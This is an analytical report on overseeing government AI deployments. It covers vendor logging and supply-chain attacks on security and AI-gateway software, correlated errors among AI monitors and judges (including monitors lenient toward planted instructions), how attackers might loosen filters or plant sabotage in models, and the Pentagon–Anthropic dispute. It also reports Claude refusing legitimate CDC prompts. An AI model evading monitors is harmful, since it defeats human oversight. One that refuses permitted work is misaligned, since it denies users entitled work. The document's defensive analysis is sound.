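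Suppose each of the 22 organisations would have had a 5% chance of noticing the theft if it had the log. With logs at all 22, the chance that at least one noticed would be 1 − 0.95^22, or about 68%. With a log at only one of them, it would be 5%. State paid for its own log, and 21 other organisations got the warning free. An agency that looks only at its own budget will tend to underinvest in such a log, since most of the benefit goes to others. (The calculation assumes that the organisations would notice or miss the theft independently, which is generous if they all use the same detection rules.)

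The board recommended that cloud providers give customers security logs at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. Microsoft had changed its practice by the time of the review. The recommended logs would also record every time the provider itself opened a customer's data. For an AI oversight layer, this would probably be the most useful record, because someone who had taken over the vendor's access would appear in it.

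A log is useful only if someone reads it. The board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, and that State's team had based its rules on three years of experience with odd mailbox activity. AI agents can now read far more log entries than a human team, which should make this work affordable for smaller agencies. But if the agent came from the vendor under suspicion, an intruder there might also be able to stop it from detecting the attack.

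### Escorts who could not judge the work they supervised

People can also supervise a vendor's engineers directly. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had for years used foreign engineers, including some in China, to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Pentagon rules restrict who may handle sensitive data, so Microsoft relied on "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands. Many escorts lacked the skill to tell a harmless command from a harmful one. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers but could not really tell whether the work was malicious.

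Microsoft replied that the arrangement followed government requirements, that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data, and that escorts received training. Within days of the article, the company stopped using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a review. In August he said the department had ended the practice, sent Microsoft a letter of concern and required an outside audit of the escort programme. ProPublica did not report that any engineer had used the arrangement to sabotage a system or steal data.

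The escorts were in much the same position as a grid supervisor who approves a relay setting without understanding it. Suppose an oversight vendor's engineer asked a cleared escort to add an exception to a filter, saying the filter was blocking too many harmless notes. Vendors often make such changes for good reasons. To refuse a harmful one, the escort would have to know the filter well enough to test the explanation. Otherwise, the escort would only leave a record of who had asked for what, which might help investigators later but would not stop the change.

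### A security scanner that opened the door to an AI gateway

In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a tool from Aqua Security that software teams use to scan their products for weaknesses. Aqua Security attributes the attack to a group called TeamPCP. The European Commission used Trivy and received a tampered version through its normal software updates. According to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on March 19. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts five days later.

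The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The account supported websites for up to 71 clients, 42 belonging to the Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies. No website went down, and the Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. Another criminal group published the data on March 28. CERT-EU has high confidence that the attackers got in through Trivy, based on the timing, the kind of access they wanted and the Commission's use of the tampered version.

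The same compromise probably reached LiteLLM, an AI gateway that sits between an organisation's applications and the AI models they call. LiteLLM does part of the job of an oversight layer's gateway, and it may hold the passwords for every model an organisation uses. On March 24, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, a public library of software packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched a customer's machine for passwords and cloud credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's maker believes the break-in began with Trivy, which the company ran to check its own software for security problems.

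Sources disagree on how long customers could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert to British health organisations, says PyPI blocked the packages almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. The longer estimate fits better with a timeline from the security firm Integrity360, which says researchers discovered the problem only at 11:48. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 that day to check.

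Luck played a large part in the discovery. A bug in the malicious code made computers start copies of the same process until they crashed. This happened at FutureSearch, an AI research company, which traced the cause. It was the first to report the problem to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Trend Micro argues that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. Trend Micro sells security products and has an interest in alarming its readers, but nothing in the other accounts suggests that a monitoring product flagged the attack first.

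Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it pinned its components to fixed versions instead of fetching the latest ones from PyPI. Pinning would not have helped a customer whose pinned version was already malicious. An attacker who could wait might insert malicious code early and use it only after customers had tested and approved that version.

By early April, the security firm Mandiant had counted more than 1,000 affected cloud environments across the whole campaign, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). The attackers also compromised KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. They seem to have wanted credentials and data, and no public account describes them switching off an AI monitor or loosening its rules. But an attacker with a gateway's credentials may be able to do both.

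Security tools are exposed partly because they handle hostile material. In one of the Claude test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude placed a software package on PyPI, and 15 outside systems downloaded it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. One belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the code, which sent out the company's credentials. Claude had not known that any of these systems existed. An AI oversight filter also reads text that strangers may have written to deceive it, so a vendor should probably give it as few credentials as possible.

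### Twelve hours inside Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Four former employees of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. The startup was working under an Anthropic programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. Abdullahi (2026) writes in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents entered through third-party software. Nobody has publicly named the products or their makers.

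Cathedral says the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. In its draft report, Cathedral describes a severe gap between what attackers can now do and how well companies protect America's most sensitive technology. It argues that weaknesses in ordinary office software were enough to endanger even a very advanced organisation.

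Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputes its importance. Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not customers' conversations with Claude, source code or the models' parameters. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports Anthropic's complaints that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral responds that it kept its access to data to a minimum, as good practice in security research requires.

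The two sides also describe the attack differently. According to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the business tools only after that failed. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. If that account is right, the defences around Claude held, the weak point was elsewhere, and the "12 hours" leaves out the time spent on the failed attempts.

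Each company has a commercial reason for its version. Cathedral sells AI security tools to businesses and government, and at least three federal agencies have hired it, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026). Anthropic was weeks away from going public. Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, gave the most useful outside opinion after reviewing the draft report at the Post's request. He called the findings significant, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the Post's reporting. He said outside applications connected to company systems are a hard problem everywhere, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

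The exposed data would still have some value to a spy targeting a government that relied on Anthropic's safeguards. The systems held contact details for some customers and business partners, and basic account records. An attacker could use these to work out who administers an agency's account and whom to impersonate. Storm-0558 had likewise collected internal documents about Microsoft's identity systems two years before it used the stolen key, although nobody has proved that the documents helped. There is no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral used the flaws at Anthropic.

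The case suggests that a buyer has to check the vendor's suppliers as well as the vendor, and agencies have a poor record on this. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2021) cites a 2020 review that found none of 23 federal agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk, the risk that a purchased product could be used for sabotage, spying or denial of service. Agencies may have improved since then.

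Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed an imaginary AI programme through the planning steps that the Pentagon's newer rules for buying software require. The core guidance gave consistent support on general cybersecurity, but much of the AI-specific advice was scattered across supplementary documents, so each programme office had to interpret it. They did not examine a real purchase, and an experienced office may well fill the gaps in the guidance. A less experienced one could approve a vendor's security without asking which scanner checks the vendor's code or which sales software can access its staff's messages.

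## Does a second vendor catch what the first one misses?

A ministry worried about a break-in or an outage at its oversight vendor can hire a second vendor. The second product may keep running when the first stops, and the ministry will also hope it catches attacks the first one misses. Whether it does depends on how often the two products make the same mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some of them began writing separate versions of the same critical program.

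### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority result. This should be much more reliable than a single version if the versions fail independently, because two rare failures would almost never coincide.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

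The versions were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. About half of all the faults involved more than one program, and programs from the two universities shared faults. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, at which this happens.

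Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper covered one small program, and they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They warned that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not reject it. They suggested waiting for more evidence before using it in systems where a failure could endanger lives. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later added that minor differences in how teams develop their software would probably do little to reduce shared faults.

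### Two monitors that each miss one attack in ten

People who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistakes. To explain why, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, started from the idea that some inputs are harder than others. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would get it wrong.

The same reasoning works for monitors. Let θ(x) be the chance that a monitor picked at random from the market misses attack x. Two monitors picked separately both miss that attack with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all attacks, this gives

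P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the average miss rate squared, which is how often both vendors would miss an attack if their misses were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across attacks. Any variation in difficulty makes this term positive, so joint misses are more common than they would be under independence.

Suppose 90% of attacks are easy, and each monitor misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each monitor misses 82% of those. Each monitor then misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10% of attacks overall. If the monitors failed independently, both would miss 1% of attacks. In fact both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%. A third monitor of the same kind would reduce this only to 5.5%. The ministry would do better to buy one monitor that misses 5% of attacks.

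Averages also overstate the benefit of a second monitor, because a competent attacker will choose attacks that are hard to catch. If the attacker has learned which attacks those are, a single monitor misses 82% of them and two monitors together still miss 67%.

A second monitor helps much more if it has trouble with different attacks than the first. Suppose it also misses 10% overall, but finds a different tenth of the attacks hard. Both monitors then miss only about 0.4% of attacks, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately different methods can have this effect, as Ghanem recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026).

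| Oversight in use | Average share of attacks missed | Share missed if the attacker sends only hard attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10% | 82% |
| Two monitors that find the same attacks hard | 6.8% | 67% |
| Two monitors that find every attack equally hard | 1% | 1% |
| Two monitors that find different attacks hard | 0.4% | 1.6% |

So a buyer needs to know which row describes two real products, and the vendors' separate miss rates can't answer that.

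### Do AI models from different companies make different mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI writing the programs instead of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 trial cases. Across one million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, when 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points, and this mistake appeared across companies and languages.

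Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and any two good programs could outvote it. Voting could not correct the mistake with the circle if two of the three programs made it. A second oversight vendor may likewise protect against a lapse by one company, but much less against errors that the whole industry makes.

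*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors among language models in general. It compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models that both erred picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

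Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, but only by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A ministry that buys the two best products may therefore get two that are unusually likely to make the same mistakes.

These percentages don't transfer directly to monitors. If two monitors can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" and both are wrong about a case, they must have given the same answer. The value of a second monitor depends on whether it errs on the same cases as the first.

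*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that can handle this. It takes the rate at which two models agree, subtracts the rate expected by chance from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides the difference by its maximum possible value. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The two monitors in the 6.8% example agree on 93.5% of attacks. Chance agreement would be 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so their score is (0.935 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.64. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives to each answer, so a near-even guess counts for less than a confident error.

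Goel and colleagues then looked at AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. A monitor does something similar when it decides whether an agent's action is acceptable. Nine judges graded 39 models' answers to about 8,700 difficult questions without seeing an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51% on a multiple-choice version with known answers.

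The preference went beyond models from the same family. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the link remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy. This is partly because a judge that gets an answer wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model. If a grid company's monitor wrongly rates a transformer as able to carry 10% more load, it will approve an agent's proposal to allow that load, whichever company made the agent.

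The study was correlational, so it could not show that similarity itself caused the higher marks. Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as capability rose among 130 models. Those models are now old, so the trend needed a test on newer ones.

### Tests on newer models and on monitors

Researchers often summarise such tests as a number of effective votes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges gave about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The best single judge did about as well as the whole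 panel on one dataset and better on two others. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of task and still found only about two effective votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, come closest to answering the question a buyer would ask. They had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two AI answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the average single judge.

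Across six strong models, the correlation between judges from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between Google's own models. In this test, a second model from another company was no more independent than one from the same company. The cause is unclear, but Ghanem suspects the training data, because models from different vendors learn from much of the same public text and code.

Hossain and colleagues did find a pair of judges, a strong commercial model and a small open-weight one, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. If two judges err at rates p and q with correlation ρ, both are wrong in a share pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)) of cases. Two strong judges that each err 8% of the time, with a correlation of 0.56, are both wrong in 4.8% of cases. Replacing one of them with an open-weight judge that errs 34% of the time, with a correlation of 0.07, lowers that figure to about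 3.6%.

The much worse judge is therefore the better partner if the aim is only to avoid joint mistakes. It would also raise far more false alarms, so its flags might be best used to prompt a closer look. Li and colleagues found something similar in panels of five and seven judges. They started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two with lower-ranked ones, which made the panels more diverse and slightly more accurate.

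Most of these tests used exam questions, sentences or pairs of answers, and there is less evidence on working monitors. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. Models were more lenient when an action appeared as their own earlier step in a conversation than when a user presented the same action for review. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction.

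The bias toward leniency was strongest when a model judged an action it had just produced, and much weaker or absent when it judged another model's action. This is a good reason not to let an agent approve its own work in the same conversation, but a weaker reason to hire a second vendor, because much of the leniency disappeared when the same model saw the action in a fresh conversation.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested four safety filters and found no clear advantage for pairs from different model families over pairs from the same one, but four filters are too few to settle the matter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that developers commonly combine safeguards without measuring whether their errors differ, so better data may not exist yet.

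### The case for one vendor

A second product that catches only a third of what the first one misses may not be worth its cost. Suppose it costs $4 million a year for licences, accreditation and staff, and a ministry faces 100 serious attacks a year. In the 6.8% example, the second product stops about three more attacks than the first would alone, so it pays for itself only if each of those would have done more than about $1.2 million of damage. For a small state that faces ten such attacks a year but pays much the same fixed costs, the threshold is over $12 million per attack.

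Small states are also short of engineers. A country with four who can tune an AI filter might get better protection from one well-tuned product than from two neglected ones. A second filter also adds false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 harmless maintenance notes a month, staff could have up to 200 notes to check instead of 100. If the AI is allowed to run only when both filters are running, and each is down 1% of the time, the AI could be unavailable nearly 2% of the time. Knight and Leveson point out that redundancy can make a system less reliable overall because there are more parts to fail.

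A single vendor is easier to hold to account. When an attack gets past two companies' products, each can argue that the other should have stopped it, and the two sets of logs may not match. With one contract, the ministry knows who has to fix the fault, although that company will have a financial reason to play it down. Ghanem argues that accountability for the decisions themselves has to stay with people, so the ministry can't hand it over to any vendor.

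A single vendor can also design its filters to fit together. If the grid company buys from two vendors, one product might check text and the other commands, while neither checks the scanned diagrams attached to a maintenance note. But buying from one vendor doesn't guarantee consistency. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) compared OpenAI's products on questions about social issues. The company's moderation filter flagged 2.4% of responses, while GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

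Two vendors may also read the same rules differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), models that applied one social network's policy usually reached the same decision, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. A ministry with two monitors would need someone with the authority and knowledge to settle such disagreements. If that official simply sided with the stricter product, the main drawback of the second monitor would be more false alarms.

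The cost argument is getting weaker, though. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that AI has made extra versions of a program far cheaper. A small state may soon be able to afford a simple second monitor of its own, even if it can't afford a second vendor. It would still have to pay for accreditation and for people to read the alerts.

### Choosing between another vendor, another method and a person

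Before signing a full contract, a buyer can test how much a particular second product would add. Suppose the grid company plants 200 known attacks and its current filter misses 20. It needs to run only those 20 through the rival's product. If the rival also misses 10% of attacks and the two products fail independently, the rival should catch about 18 of the 20. If both tend to miss the same attacks, as in the 6.8% example, the rival will catch six or seven. Even this small sample would usually be enough to distinguish the two cases.

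Such a trial works because filters fail often enough for evaluators to count the failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently when the software must almost never fail. The trial's result can also go out of date. If the grid company sends both vendors every attack that got through, each product should improve, but the two may grow more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off with a formal model.

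A second vendor helps most when the problem is specific to the first company, such as a bad update, a break-in, an outage or an unnoticed decline in its filter. The two products' blind spots matter less in those cases, as long as the companies don't share a cloud or an underlying model. A different method should help more than a second vendor against attacks that are hard for AI models in general to catch. Ghanem lists ordinary rule-based software and mathematical proof as checks that don't share a language model's blind spots, at least for the kinds of fault they cover.

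The grid company already has such a check in its gateway. A cleverly worded maintenance note might cause the agent and two AI filters to accept that a relay needs a 10% higher setting. The gateway doesn't use the note, so it would still hold any change above its 5% limit. But a rule covers only what someone can write down in advance, and this one can't detect whether the agent's summary of the alarms is misleading. A second AI monitor is more useful than a second rule for checking the summary.

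People's mistakes differ from those of AI models and, to some extent, from each other's. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on tasks where the nine AI judges provided just over two. But Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check. The grid company could hide the monitors' scores until its supervisor has recorded a decision.

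A human check is worthwhile mainly when there is time to think and a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. It is also the only one of these checks that can catch a bad rule, such as a 5% limit that is too generous for an old transformer. A supervisor can consider each proposed relay change properly when there are five a week, but will probably approve whatever the monitors let through when there are 500 a day.

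## Who decides what the system forbids when vendor and government disagree?

A supervisor at the grid company might decide that a 5% limit is wrong for an old transformer. The company can change a limit it wrote itself, but if a vendor put the limit in a contract or trained it into a model, the company has to ask the vendor, which may refuse. The Pentagon and Anthropic publicly had this kind of disagreement in 2026. The fullest record of it is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin based on emails, memos and sworn statements from both sides.

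### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy was looser than the public one, allowing uses including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. While those limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

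The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI can do things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could resolve the first objection, but the second would probably require a new law as well.

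On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services. Under that clause, only the law and the department's reading of it limit how it can use those services.

Michael also had a more practical worry. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 4 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other role in operational decisions. Even so, if an exception took twenty minutes to approve, it would be useless to an air-defence crew with four minutes before drones arrive.

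Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and, by Anthropic's undisputed account, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The second threat implied that Anthropic was too important to lose, which conflicted with the first threat's premise that it was too dangerous to buy from.

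Amodei refused on February 26. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. President Trump responded at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave agencies such as the War Department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

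The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4, the same day that Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems within 180 days. (The appeals court dates that order March 6.)

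The government had more leverage over Anthropic than lock-in gave Anthropic over the government. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the government's full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much. More than a hundred of its business customers wrote to ask how the measures would affect them.

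### How hard Claude was to remove

Civilian agencies dropped Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for offering AI to other agencies. The Treasury had no Anthropic models left by the end of the following week. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Many of these users probably had Claude as a chatbot or as one of several available models, which made it easier to replace.

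The military had built Claude into more of its systems, often through contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts and had no clear guidance on how to handle work that Claude had helped produce.

Lawsuits complicated the removal. On March 26 Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of two formal designations. In April the administration was letting employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. But Lin had allowed the department to switch suppliers, and the second designation stayed in force.

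The department's own 180-day deadline passed at the start of September. By Michael's count that month, about a tenth of the classified systems still had to move, which would mean the department narrowly missed the deadline, though the injunction may have slowed some of the work. No public source appears to confirm that the department has since finished.

Meanwhile, other officials wanted more from Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and offered it to government partners. According to news reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were deploying it within weeks. Michael's memo had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" the month before. The department could replace the Claude models it already had, but it was drawn back as soon as Anthropic produced a model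 that others could not match, which suggests that a buyer's independence from a vendor may not last.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn statement on March 17, he called such interference reasonably likely.

Anthropic answered that it had no such power, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A delivered Claude Gov model is a fixed set of parameters. Once the model is on the department's systems, Anthropic can't open it, alter it or shut it down, and can't see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic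 would have had no direct way of knowing.

The government then changed its argument. In a second statement a week later, Michael dropped the claim about interference during an operation and discussed only new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They said the concern was that Anthropic might secretly train a future version to follow the company's moral and policy judgments.

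The argument about updates is stronger. A buyer can keep a version it has tested, but within months it will want a newer one, which comes with whatever rules the developer has trained into it. The department and its cloud providers test each version before use, and Judge Lin pointed out that the government had not explained why those tests would miss a planted change. But some changes would be hard to find, because a model trained to do poor work on one rare kind of order could pass every test that didn't include that kind of order.

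But the same is true of every developer. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, at a May hearing in the parallel case, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said the government would still face an unpredictable model. Replacing Claude with another company's model would not remove either worry.

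The government also relied on two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop anything.

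The CDC case seems to be the more useful warning, even though it was resolved. The developer had written rules for the general public, and they blocked a legitimate government user it hadn't considered, without anyone deciding to obstruct the agency.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The older law, Section 3252, dates from Congress's worry around 2010 about attacks through imported technology. Under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

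| | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain law |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, or "manipulate" the product |
| Does an open contract restriction count? | No | Yes |
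| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Unlawful, because none came beforehand | A later chance to respond was enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts and found that a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. The law also required Hegseth to determine that no less intrusive measure would be enough, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

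Lin also struck down the ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in statute. She rejected the company's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

In April, the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, a sign of how it might rule. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

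Katsas wrote the September opinion and Rao joined it. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes how Claude works by training it not to do certain things, and that this training may "deny" the department a function it wants. In their reading, the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product with that effect, and its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report that quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

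The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but found that this didn't help the company because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

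The two courts disagreed about the government's motive but did not contradict each other on the law. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The evidence on motive allows either view. Amodei refused the clause and criticised the department in the same statement, so the timing doesn't show which one the government was responding to. Michael's memo supports both explanations, because it attributes the growing risk first to Anthropic's terms of service and later to its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin emphasized that the restrictions had existed for two years before anyone in the department called them a security risk. The government pointed out that Amodei had also campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty.

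Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that "manipulate" in the 2018 law must mean deliberate subversion and deceit because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On that reading, the word would not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk being treated as a national security threat itself. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

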